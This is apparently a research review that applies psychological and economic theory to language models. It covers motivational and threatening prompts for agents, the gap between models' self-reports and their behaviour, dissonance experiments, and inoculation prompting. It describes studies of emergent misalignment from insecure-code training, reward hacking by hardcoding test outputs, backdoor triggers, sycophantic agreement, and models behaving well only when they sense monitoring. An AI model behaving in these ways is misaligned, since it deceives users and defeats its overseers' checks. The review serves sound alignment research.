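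The messages had larger effects on choice. Without a message, each task in a pair had a 50% chance of being chosen. Models chose a task 81% of the time when it came with a promise of $1,000, 62% when it came with a threat of punishment, and about 12% when the message called it futile. People choose paid tasks for what the money can buy. The models could not have used the money, and may have chosen the paid task because people do.

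Programmers have been trying to motivate AI agents for some time. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) reports that a collection of threatening prompts for coding agents has received more than 13,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. These prompts warn the agent, for instance, that a better model will replace it if it fails. WUJI's alternative, based partly on self-determination theory, tells the agent that its user trusts its ability and judgement.

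WUJI first gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine tasks based on real bugs in a program of about 3,000 lines. The model did each task once with the trusting prompt and once with no motivational prompt. With the trusting prompt, it found 51 problems that the task descriptions had not mentioned, compared with 32 without it. WUJI designed the prompt, chose the tasks and scored the results by hand. The figures are also inconsistent, because the reported total with the trusting prompt is 33 problems, although by WUJI's definition that total should include the 51 unmentioned ones.

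WUJI improved on the first study by automating the second, adding a threatening prompt, and running all nine tasks five times under each of the three conditions, for 135 results in total. The agent found an average of 48.2 unmentioned problems per run with the trusting prompt, 42.4 with the threatening prompt and 38.6 with neither. The trusting prompt's advantage was statistically significant over no prompt (p = 0.016) but not over the threatening prompt (p = 0.249). The trusting prompt did, however, lead to significantly more steps of investigation. WUJI concludes that fear is "motivationally inert for AI agents", but with only five runs per condition, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

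The trusting prompt also contained a five-step method for debugging and advice on dealing with uncertainty, so trust might have had nothing to do with its success. WUJI acknowledges that the study did not test the parts of the prompt separately. A fairer test would give every agent the same method and vary only whether the wording was trusting, threatening or neutral. Until someone does this, the study is better evidence for telling agents how to investigate than for meeting their psychological needs.

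### What does a questionnaire measure?

Nahum and colleagues' ratings were consistent, but that doesn't show that they measured motivation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a clinical thermometer in boiling water, which shows the same maximum reading every time, but you learn very little about the water from it.

Psychologists call the missing evidence construct validity. It is evidence that a test score reflects a construct, which is something researchers can't observe directly, such as motivation or caution. Lin says that a test that is valid for people isn't automatically valid for a language model, because the model may produce the same answers in a different way. On one strict view that Lin describes, a test is valid only if what it is supposed to measure exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score.

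Suppose a hospital wants a cautious AI assistant and compares models by asking them about their habits. Its questions would need to cover the relevant kinds of caution, such as refusing dangerous requests and admitting uncertainty. The hospital would also need to know whether a model's answers come from whatever makes it cautious or from a memory of how assistants usually describe themselves. Answers to related questions should agree, and the scores should predict what the models do when a nurse asks about a dose. The hospital should also consider what would happen to patients if it relied on scores that were wrong.

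In June 2026, Contreras carried out much of this check in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Earlier researchers had mostly given models personality tests designed for people, so poor results might only have shown that human traits were the wrong ones to measure. Contreras wrote 300 questions about things that AI assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The answers fell into five groups, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Guardedness is close to the caution the hospital wants.

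The guardedness questions were highly consistent with each other, with a reliability of 0.94 out of 1. Contreras then collected the models' answers to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them. The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62. Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them, and the highest correlation one could expect to see, even if both measured exactly the same trait, is:

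√(0.94 × 0.62) ≈ 0.76

Contreras found a correlation of −0.14. Models that described themselves as more cautious were, if anything, slightly less cautious, though the result is also compatible with no relationship. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it as far more guarded. The hospital would have learned almost nothing from its questionnaire, despite the excellent reliability.

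The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings across the five traits was 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even this could be due to chance, and self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. Three AI judges also rated the answers. For responsiveness, roughly how helpful and engaged a model is, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive, but it is still a good reason to be careful about using one AI system as the only judge of another's self-description.

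Han, Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar gap with human personality tests in *The Personality Illusion* (2025). They gave 12 post-trained models questionnaires on self-control and the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), then had the models do tasks that psychologists use with people. One was a card game that measures willingness to take risks. In another, the model gave its view on a moral dilemma and then saw a user disagree, to test whether it would change its answer.

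Only about 24% of the relationships between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance. The largest models did somewhat better, and Qwen3 235B matched the human direction in 82% of cases. The gap between models and people may therefore narrow as models become more capable, but most of the large models were not clearly better than chance.

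When Han and colleagues also prompted models to adopt an agreeable persona, the models described themselves as much more agreeable but did not consistently give in to users more often. A prompt for self-control changed the questionnaire answers without reliably changing how the models played the card game. In humans, personality scores do have some connection with later behaviour, although a person who resolves to be agreeable often finds it easier to say so than to do it.

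### Where self-descriptions come from

In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (July 2026) propose that the gap arises from two effects of post-training on a model's self-description. The first, which they call persona installation, teaches the model to present itself as warm, absorbed in its work and interested in meaning. The second, attribution gating, can stop the model from attributing distress, loss of control or dangerous ambitions to itself.

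They tested the theory by giving a 48-question inventory to 206 models with publicly available weights. These included 67 pairs, each consisting of the same model before and after post-training. Scores for the warm self-portrait rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise appeared at all 11 organisations whose models they tested. Base models can't take a questionnaire in the same format as finished assistants, so part of the difference might come from how the researchers asked the questions.

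The second process was less uniform. Post-training hardly changed the average score for distress and similar claims, but larger post-trained models tended to have lower scores, a trend not found among base models. One Qwen model's score fell from 0.47 to 0.08 after post-training. Plisiecki and colleagues did not predict this relationship with size, so other researchers should try to reproduce it.

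Models that deny distress can evidently still describe it. In an earlier test of 41 assistants, those that claimed the least distress gave it an average score of 0.19 when answering as themselves and 0.47 when answering as a person. The scores of those that claimed the most distress changed little, from 0.54 to 0.58.

This resembles the way people describe themselves in job interviews. Candidates have learned that "I love a challenge" is a good answer and "I sometimes panic" is a bad one, but they usually know that their answers are selective. A model may have no more accurate self-description to withhold, because training changed its self-descriptions without giving it a way to compare them with its behaviour. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that self-reports mostly reflect how models were trained to answer. On this account, a model's statement that it is eager to help is evidence about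 its post-training and perhaps little else.

### Do these findings conflict?

Nahum and colleagues found that self-reports predict behaviour, while Han and colleagues and Contreras found that they mostly don't, but the studies made different comparisons. Nahum and colleagues tested whether a model does better on the tasks it rates more highly. Contreras tested whether a model that describes itself as more cautious than other models really is more cautious. A model's ratings of tasks could therefore be informative even if its account of its own character is not, just as a person may know that they prefer gardening to filing and still be wrong to think that they are tidier than their neighbours.

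The task ratings may also have predicted performance because the models recognised tasks that they couldn't do or were supposed to refuse, which has little to do with motivation. Nahum and colleagues included both kinds of task, and a model might rate them low and then score badly because it couldn't or wouldn't complete them. Explanations for very low ratings often included words such as "capable", "physical", "illegal" and "unethical". Reported motivation also correlated at 0.78 with the models' confidence that they could do the task.

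A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks are impossible or forbidden. A model gives these tasks an average motivation rating of 30, compared with 80 for the rest, and its average performance is 4.5 on these tasks and 6 on the rest. Within each group, ratings and performance vary independently, with standard deviations of 15 and 1.2. The correlation across all the tasks would then be about 0.36, in the range that Nahum and colleagues found, even though the ratings wouldn't predict performance within either group. Task difficulty could therefore explain their result, though this example doesn't prove that it does. A better test would use only tasks that the model can do well, and check whether it still does better on those it rates highly.

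The choice of judge may have made the correlation look stronger. GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own, and Contreras's results suggest that AI judges can agree with self-reports more than human judges do. He compared models, however, so the same bias might not affect comparisons between tasks. Answer length, which can be measured without a judge, had a weaker relationship with motivation. But length is a crude measure of effort, since the best answer to some questions is one word.

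The ten messages provide a more direct test, because they changed the ratings while the tasks stayed the same. Raising the ratings didn't usually improve a model's work, as it should have if they measured something that makes a model work better. Han and colleagues saw much the same thing when they prompted models to be agreeable. In both studies, a few words of instruction changed what the model said about itself, but its behaviour often didn't change to match. This is a problem for both kinds of self-report, even though the original correlations seemed to conflict.

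Nahum and colleagues suggest that developers might use motivation ratings as an additional training signal. That would be risky, because rewarding models for reporting motivation could teach them to report more of it without working any harder. A company that based bonuses on how enthusiastic its staff said they were would run the same risk.

### Better evidence of motives

For most purposes, what a model chooses is better evidence than what it says about itself, as long as it has to follow through on the choice. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. *AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) tested 20 leading models from ten companies, which had to do the tasks they chose. In one test, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They picked the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Different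 models also had similar preferences about which questions to answer and which kinds of work to do.

This is closer to the human pattern than a rating is, because a model that chooses the longer version has to do the extra work. But the explanation may be different. People avoid tedious work because it bores and tires them, while a model might choose the short version because it has learned that readers don't want pages of repetitive text. According to *AI Revealed Preferences*, many of the preferences are hard to explain by what developers train models to do. That still leaves several possible causes, including training on human text.

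Researchers can also create the appearance of a preference by forcing a model to choose. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorse in general with the choices they make in particular situations. The two agreed much better when models could decline to rank values they had no clear view about. But when models could also give a neutral answer in the particular situations, many did so most of the time, and the agreement disappeared or even reversed. A model that picks honesty over kindness when it has to choose one may not have much of a preference between them.

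The layout of a question can matter too. Lin describes an experiment on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. Researchers should therefore vary the order, labels and wording, let the model say that it has no preference, and check which preferences persist. Nahum and colleagues did randomise the order of their pairs. Indirect measures may also help. Lin reports that one test, which asked models to associate neutral words with positive or negative ones, predicted the tone of their writing with correlations above 0.85. The questionnaires predicted far less well, although the tone of someone's writing is very different from their motives.

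Performance is good evidence about motivation only when ability stays the same. If an agent writes code that passes its tests, then writes code that fails them after its user calls the project pointless, its ability probably hasn't changed. Automatic tests also avoid relying on another model to judge the code. But the agent may have taken the remark as a hint that the work didn't matter and acted on it, so an experiment would need to rule that out before anyone called the agent demotivated.

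*from personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that two models could behave identically on almost every ordinary request while pursuing different objectives. One might be helpful because it prioritises the user's interests, and the other because it responds to signs of monitoring. The essay recommends examining the models' internals and testing them in situations where they would behave differently. Sofroniew and colleagues did some of this when they steered a model using its own representation of desperation.

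Changing the circumstances can help explain why the assistant praised the flawed business plan. It might be bad at spotting such flaws, or it might tend to praise whatever the user seems to like. Asking it would be of little use, because models describe their own habits poorly. Instead, the user could submit the same plan in a new conversation and say that a competitor wrote it. If the assistant then finds the flaw, it was able to find it all along, and its earlier praise depended more on the user than on the plan.

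## Do a model's own actions reshape its character, as people's actions do?

People who keep praising their boss's plans may come to believe the plans are good. Psychologists have several theories of how people's actions change their attitudes, and something similar could happen to language models during a conversation or during training. An assistant that has just praised a business plan might then rate it more highly. A model trained to produce flattery or faulty code might develop a character that fits that behaviour and affects its unrelated work.

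### How people's actions change their attitudes

Leon Festinger set out his theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, he held that people feel uncomfortable when two related thoughts conflict, and that the discomfort motivates them to remove the conflict. The discomfort depends on the proportion of conflicting thoughts to agreeing ones, with important thoughts counting for more. People could remove the conflict by behaving differently, but changing their minds is often easier. *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a 2025 Harvard news article, gives Festinger's example of a smoker who learns about the dangers of smoking, then finds fault with the evidence or remembers a chain-smoking 90-year-old grandmother.

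Festinger and James Carlsmith tested the theory in 1959. They had people turn pegs on a board, a very boring task, and then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who had lied for $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who had lied for $20 did. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to tell a small lie. People paid only $1 had more of a conflict to resolve, and they could resolve it by deciding that the task had been interesting.

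Daryl Bem explained the same result without appealing to discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people often work out their attitudes much as an observer would, by looking at what they did and why they might have done it. A man who praises a task for $1 may conclude that he liked it, but he can't conclude that if he was paid $20, because the money explains the praise. Bem described the peg experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess how much a participant had enjoyed the task. Their guesses followed the same pattern, although they had told no lies to feel uncomfortable about. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* reports that psychologists later came to see the theories as covering different cases. Self-perception fits better when people's attitudes are vague, and dissonance when an action clearly contradicts a firm belief.

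Bem's reasoning also suggests that a reward can reduce someone's interest in an activity they already enjoy, which psychologists call overjustification. In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. When the pens were back in the classroom a week or two later, the children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about half as much time with them as the others did. A child who draws to get a certificate has less reason to think "I draw because I like it". Economists call a similar effect crowding out, as when payment discourages people who would have helped for nothing.

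All these accounts predict that an outside reason for an act, such as generous pay or an order, will weaken the act's effect on the person's attitudes. Later researchers usually varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than how much they were paid. They asked students to write essays against their own views, and typically found that students moved further towards the essay's position if they felt free to say no.

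This finding has not replicated well. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 recruits. The study they modelled it on had only ten people in each group. Students in the high-choice condition felt freer to decline than those in the low-choice condition (6.50 compared with 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but the two groups' attitudes to the policy were almost identical afterwards (2.60 and 2.66). Writing the essay seems to have made some difference, because students who argued for an unwelcome policy had different attitudes to it from students who wrote about something else.

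Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the same data and found that students who argued against their own views changed their attitudes only if they reported a high degree of choice. This is weaker evidence than the original comparison, because the researchers measured how free the students felt rather than randomly assigning it. Students who came to agree with their essays may, as a result, remember having written them willingly.

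### GPT-4o's essays about Vladimir Putin

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) ran the essay experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the main study's 900 conversations, the model wrote a favourable essay about Vladimir Putin, an unfavourable one or, as a control, an essay about the normal distribution in statistics. In half the conversations, the researchers simply instructed it to write the essay. In the other half, they said it could choose freely which side to take, but that they already had more essays of one kind and would find the other kind more useful. Experimenters use much the same wording with people. The researchers then told GPT-4o to ignore the essay and give its true view, and it answered four questions about Putin on seven-point scales.

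The model's ratings shifted in the direction of the essay it had written. Lehr and colleagues measured the gap between the favourable and unfavourable conditions with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores within each group. The gap was 3.23 when the prompt demanded the essay and 4.18 when it offered a choice. One of the meta-analyses that Vaidis and colleagues cite found an average effect of 0.81 in human experiments of this kind.

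The comparison with people exaggerates the difference. One model answering 150 times will probably vary less than 150 different people, and dividing by a smaller spread makes *d* larger. Still, the ratings themselves changed a lot. Harvard reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing the favourable essay than after the unfavourable one, and that the researchers found the same pattern with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

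About three quarters of the change appeared even when the model had no choice. On the standardised scale that Lehr and colleagues used, the gap was 2.32 with a choice and 1.76 without one. Dissonance theory predicts little or no change in people under orders. Lehr and colleagues suggest the model changed without a choice simply because a language model continues text in keeping with what came before, so praise makes more praise likely. They attribute the remaining quarter to something like a human drive for consistency, and even to a "functional analog" of a sense of self, while denying that the model is conscious or experiences dissonance as people do. To check whether the model had simply written better essays when it had a choice, they had another model, Claude 3.5, rate the essays. Controlling for essay quality hardly changed the result.

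Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, tested whether it mattered who wrote the essay. GPT-4o wrote it in some conversations, and the user supplied it in others. The ratings shifted in both cases. People can also be persuaded by an essay they read, but dissonance can't explain a shift after somebody else's essay, because it requires the person to have done something.

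However, Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, so their experiment explains only the least disputed three quarters of the gap. For the rest, they argue that small, arbitrary changes of wording can have large effects on a model, and that switching from ordering to offering may be one such change. In their *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance. They also say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

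Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o reproduced a pattern from its training data. Dissonance experiments are a standard topic in introductory psychology courses, so the model has almost certainly learned from many descriptions of people who change their minds after choosing freely. This would explain why choice affected the model as textbooks describe, even though the large human replication found no effect of choice. Researchers could check this by phrasing the choice in dozens of ways that don't resemble the classic experiments, and by testing whether the effect of choice disappears when someone else has written the essay.

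### Rival theories with the same predictions

Even if GPT-4o had behaved exactly as people do, that would not have shown which theory applied to it. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem using simulated participants built on Gemma 2, a small Google model. Each participant had a name, a personality and a set of memories. Before acting, it answered a series of questions that depended on the theory being tested.

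The dissonance version had steps for listing the participant's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour, finding conflicts among them and picking a way to resolve them. A version based on Elliot Aronson's self-consistency theory covered only conflicts with the participant's view of themselves as moral and competent. The self-perception version left out conflict and used three questions: what kind of person the participant was, what kind of situation this was, and what such a person would do in it. A plain version had no theory built in. In the peg experiment, the researchers raised the payments to $5 and $200 to allow for inflation. The average ratings of the task, on a scale from −5 to +5, were as follows.

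| Participants | Small payment | Large payment | No request to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in 1959 | 1.35 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| Dissonance version | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Self-consistency version | 0.77 | 0.39 | −0.81 |
| Self-perception version | 0.94 | −0.02 | −0.46 |
| Plain version | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.40 |

All three theories reproduced the main result, a higher rating after the small payment than after the large one. They also passed two other classic tests, including one in which participants who expected to have to eat a dead earthworm often ate it even when the experimenter offered a way out. The plain version never ate the worm, and it rated the pegs slightly higher after the larger payment.

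Matyas and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the simulations until every theory produced the expected result. Some early simulated participants treated peg-turning as a mindfulness exercise and enjoyed it, and others raised concerns about research ethics instead of feeling disgusted by the worm. The researchers added memories in which the participant found the pegs tedious and considered $5 a very small sum. The dissonance version also included an explicit instruction that people usually rationalise what they have done. The simulations are therefore weak evidence about which theory is true of people. But they show that each theory is sufficient to produce the pattern, so we can't infer from the pattern which theory, if any, describes a model.

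The plain version's failure is a reason not to assume that every language model picks up this human tendency from text. It doesn't contradict the GPT-4o result, though, because Gemma 2 is a much smaller model and had a different task.

### The same flawed code, with and without a request

The essay about Putin stops affecting the model once the conversation ends. Training has lasting effects, so its consequences for alignment are more serious. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained on examples of insecure code became more likely to express anti-human views in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The effect was much weaker when the examples gave an educational reason for writing insecure code.

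The persona selection model, the theory that training selects a character for the Assistant, offers a way to work through the difference. Suppose that before training the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a careful Assistant over a malicious one. In a training example, a user asks for a program that stores customers' passwords, and the answer contains a security hole that it doesn't mention. If a malicious Assistant would write such an answer half the time and a careful one only one time in a hundred, the example favours malice by:

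0.5 / 0.01 = 50

The odds against a malicious Assistant fall from 1,000 to 1 to only 20 to 1. Now suppose that the user teaches a class on computer security and asks for a program with a hole in it, and that the answer contains exactly the same code. A careful Assistant would help the teacher about as readily as a malicious one, say nine times in ten:

0.9 / 0.9 = 1

The odds don't change. These figures are invented, but they show how code that would otherwise be evidence about its author can stop being evidence once there is a reason for it. Bem's outside observers reasoned the same way about the man paid $20.

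In October 2025, two teams turned this idea into a training method called inoculation prompting. Developers who have to train on flawed examples add an instruction that requests or describes the flaw, then remove the instruction when the model goes into use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by training the model on insecure code with one of several short texts before each example. One text described the model as a malicious, evil assistant, and another described it as helpful and honest except that its code often had a subtle error. Both greatly reduced the broad misalignment, but a placebo text worded like the second, without the mention of errors, did not.

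The trained model still wrote insecure code without the added text. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because their text targeted broad misalignment rather than the coding habit. The model learned to write bad code without taking on a malicious character. This is useful for containing the damage from bad examples, but it doesn't make the code any safer to use.

Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on harmless answers. A model trained to express odd tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, became more misaligned in general. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Telling the model during training that it was malicious and evil reduced this misalignment too, although nothing in the examples was malicious. They propose that the model "perceives" bad intent in such data, and that the added text accounts for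 it. Perhaps odd tastes suggest a contrary character in human text, but the experiment doesn't test this.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) studied how to keep a model from learning bad habits in training. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that cheated to pass a visible test, for instance by simply returning 12 if the test expected 12. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers didn't want. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass the given test and fail on other inputs, the model cheated less afterwards. With two of the four instructions they tried, it also wrote more correct programs than before training, even though all the training examples cheated. It may have learned Python and the answer format from the examples without learning to cheat. Irrelevant instructions, such as not to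 use the programming language C#, worked much less well.

### Where self-perception fits, and where it fails

Self-perception theory predicts that an outside reason for a behaviour will weaken only the inferences drawn from that behaviour. Wichers and colleagues found something close to this when they studied flattery. They trained Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposes the right answer to a maths problem and the assistant praises the user and agrees. Because the user was always right in training, the model also learned to agree with users who were wrong. Adding a note to the training prompts that the user's answer was correct usually reduced this effect. A correct answer is a good reason to agree, so agreeing no longer suggests that the assistant is a flatterer. Adding a request for praise mostly didn't reduce agreement with wrong users, but it did make the model less gushing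 after training.

Tan and colleagues found similar specificity with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. They trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a particular marker, and it became broadly misaligned whenever the marker was present. Telling the model during training that it was evil did little to prevent this, but telling it that it became evil only when a request contained an unusual token worked well, even without specifying the token.

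Other results can't sensibly be explained by motives. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. When the prompts mentioned the capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish without capitals. Wichers and colleagues trained a model to score restaurant reviews, using a dataset where every review that mentioned ambience was positive. Stating this rule in the training prompts made the model much less likely to rely on it later. A model can learn either pattern without inferring anything about its own character, so inoculation can't depend on anything as specific as self-perception.

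Tan and colleagues propose a more general explanation: the added text makes the training examples less surprising. When a model trains on example text, the push on each fragment's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gave that fragment. If the model gives a Spanish word a 2% chance of coming next, the push is 0.98. If the prompt has already raised that chance to 90%, the push is only 0.10. Training then has little left to change, so the model is less likely to start speaking Spanish everywhere.

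This account predicts that prompts which bring out a behaviour more strongly before training should protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 for cheating on code in one model, 0.57 for flattery, 0.69 for abusive replies on Reddit and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. But the account is incomplete, because some prompts protected Qwen 2 against cheating even though none had made it cheat before training. With flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave", a difference we would not expect from either surprise or psychology.

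Training is also very different from reflection. A woman who considers why she lied for a dollar can reason about it, reject the obvious conclusion, or ask a friend. Training changes a model's weights directly, without requiring the model to consider anything. In these experiments, the model hadn't even done what it supposedly drew conclusions about. Researchers had collected or written the answers and trained the model to imitate them, so the process was more like growing up on stories about a liar than telling a lie oneself.

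Reinforcement learning is a better counterpart to human action, because the model produces the answers that the training then rewards. Neither team tested inoculation under reinforcement learning, but Tan and colleagues cite work by Ariana Azarbal and others in which a similar change of prompts reduced cheating in that setting, so the method may carry over. The training reward still differs from the children's certificate, because the children knew about the certificate while they were drawing, whereas a model may have no information about its score when it writes an answer. If anything in training acts as an outside reason, it is more likely to be the prompt than the reward.

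A reason, then, changes what an act means to a person, while the prompt seems to change the contexts in which a model shows a behaviour. Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculated model may learn to show a trait only in a certain context, and they found the trait fairly easy to bring back. A model trained on insecure code could become broadly misaligned again when given a short statement about the security of its code, even though that statement had not appeared in training. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked to. They also saw early signs that it protects less well as training goes on. Inoculation also requires developers to know which bad behaviour to name, and they often won't.

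Self-perception theory suggests that ordering trainees to cheat could help keep them honest, because the order might give them an excuse. Few managers would try this, since the order would also teach trainees that the company wants them to cheat. The remedy may be more practical for models than for people, because developers can delete the order afterwards.

Crowding out suggests that inoculation might remove good traits too. It removed harmless traits, such as writing in capitals, as readily as harmful ones. If every example of honesty in training comes with an instruction to be honest, the model may learn little more than to be honest when instructed. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they added requests for bad behaviour to good examples, but this doesn't test whether requests for good behaviour weaken it. A direct test would train two models on the same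 honest answers, one with the instruction and one without, and compare their honesty when the prompt doesn't mention it.

### Labels and descriptions of AI

People also learn who they are from what others call them. Labelling theory, which Howard Becker and other sociologists developed in the 1960s, holds that calling someone deviant can produce more deviance. After a boy steals a bicycle, his teachers and neighbours may start to treat him as a thief. Other parents keep their children away from him, shopkeepers watch him and employers turn him down. With fewer honest opportunities and mostly dishonest friends, he may come to see himself as a thief and steal again.

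Models learn from text that describes AI systems. Claude Opus 4's talk of making paperclips probably came from such text. If enough documents portray AI assistants as deceitful, training on them could make the Assistant more likely to be deceitful. Descriptions may also help. Tan and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which developers added descriptive labels to pre-training text, and report that this can improve alignment.

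One of their own experiments shows that a label can gain its effect through training. They first trained a small model to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capital letters when told "You are Alice". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, each preceded by "You are Bob". The model learned to use capitals but not Spanish, much as if the prompt had mentioned Spanish. The name had no such meaning before the first round of training. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals than "You are Bob" had on Spanish, so learned labels don't all work equally well.

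Inoculation seems to contradict labelling theory. Tan and colleagues told a model in every training example that it was malicious and evil, and it ended up less malicious than a model trained on the same examples without the label. Few people would expect this treatment to improve a child's behaviour. One likely reason for the result is that the researchers removed the label before they tested the model, whereas a criminal record stays with a person. The label also appeared next to bad behaviour that it could explain. Stories about evil AI instead present malice as a fact about AI systems in general, and no one removes them when training ends.

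The same sentence about AI could therefore have opposite effects, depending on where developers put it. If they attach it to bad examples as a temporary instruction, it may keep the bad behaviour from becoming part of the model's usual character, whereas in ordinary training documents it may make that character worse. Researchers could test this by training one model with "AI assistants are malicious" in its prompts and another with the same claim spread through news stories and essays, then comparing how the two behave on the same ordinary tasks.

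## What does the economics of delegation explain about AI systems?

Economists who study delegation usually take people's aims as given and ask what arrangement would lead one person to do what another wants. For example, an employer who can't change a worker's character can change what the worker gains by doing the job well. Economists call the person who hands over a task the principal and the person who carries it out the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things and the principal can't see everything the agent knows or does. Developers seem to be in the principal's position when they train an AI system, as do users when they ask it to write a program.

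### Getting a miner to work hard, and to stay

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) explains the theory with a gold mine. The miner can work hard or take it easy, and the owner can't see which. A good result is worth $2,000 to the owner and a bad one $500. The chance of a good result is two in three if the miner works hard and one in three if he takes it easy. On a fixed wage, he gains nothing by working hard, so he takes it easy. The owner foresees this, pays as little as possible, and makes $1,000 on average.

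Now suppose the owner pays $100 for a good result and nothing for a bad one. Hard work raises the miner's average pay from about $33 to about $67, so he will work hard if the extra effort costs him no more than the $33 difference. The owner's average profit rises to about $1,433. Economists call the condition that this bonus has to meet the incentive constraint:

average pay for hard work − cost of hard work ≥ average pay for easy work − cost of easy work

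A contract also has to be better than walking away, which economists call the participation constraint:

average pay − cost of effort ≥ value of the best alternative

Rauba and colleagues assume for simplicity that the miner has no alternative, not even unemployment. Suppose instead that another job would be worth $50 to him, and that hard work costs him $33. The bonus leaves him about $33 better off than doing nothing, so he takes the other job. To keep him, the owner has to add a fixed payment of about $17.

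Neither constraint clearly applies to a language model. A longer, more careful answer uses more electricity and time for the company that runs the model, but there is no good evidence that producing it is a burden to the model. Nobody pays the model, and it can't leave to work for a competitor. It can refuse a request, but developers train it when to refuse and can train it to stop refusing. If the theory is useful for AI, it is probably for what the principal can learn from it about measurement and ignorance.

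### What the principal can't see

Some of what the principal doesn't know is already true before the deal. The buyer of a used car can't tell a good one from a "lemon", so he offers a price somewhere in between, and people with good cars stop selling. Economists call this adverse selection. The mine owner's problem, called moral hazard, arises after the deal, when the miner can slack unseen.

*Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) argues that companies adopting language models have both problems. A company choosing between models can't see what dispositions each one picked up in training, and once it has put a model to work it can't check every answer. The paper matches the standard remedies to existing practice. Companies can screen models as employers screen applicants, by testing them, including with prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Developers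 publish model cards, which describe a model and its test results, much as applicants show employers their degrees. Companies can also monitor a model as managers monitor staff, by checking its output before it reaches a customer.

The comparison with degrees is the weakest. In Michael Spence's model of the job market, employers can infer something about ability from a degree because getting one is harder for less able people. Unless outsiders can check a model card, a developer can write a flattering one for a bad model about as easily as for a good one. A model's description of itself takes even less effort to produce, and Contreras found that models that described themselves as cautious were no more cautious than others.

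Rauba and colleagues focus on systems in which one AI agent divides up a job and delegates the parts to others. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and the supervising agent doesn't see everything the others have read. Rauba and colleagues argue that this does no harm as long as all the agents share the same aims and report truthfully. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, disagrees, because an agent with exactly the right aims can still do something the principal doesn't want if either lacks information. LaCroix is more convincing on this point, since even an honest research assistant may leave out an important detail if nobody told her what the report was for.

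LaCroix uses principal-agent theory to sort alignment problems along three axes: objectives, information and principals. The assistant that praised a business plan with a fatal flaw had problems on all three. Its objective was faulty because its training reward counted agreement as quality. The user lacked the information to tell whether the praise was deserved. There were also several principals with different interests: the company may want customers who come back, the user wants a business that survives, and the user's bank wants its loan repaid. Correcting the training reward would not settle whose interests should come first. Problems on one axis can also worsen problems on another. LaCroix's example is predictive policing, in which a system trained on biased arrest records serves the police, while the people it affects most have the least power to correct it.

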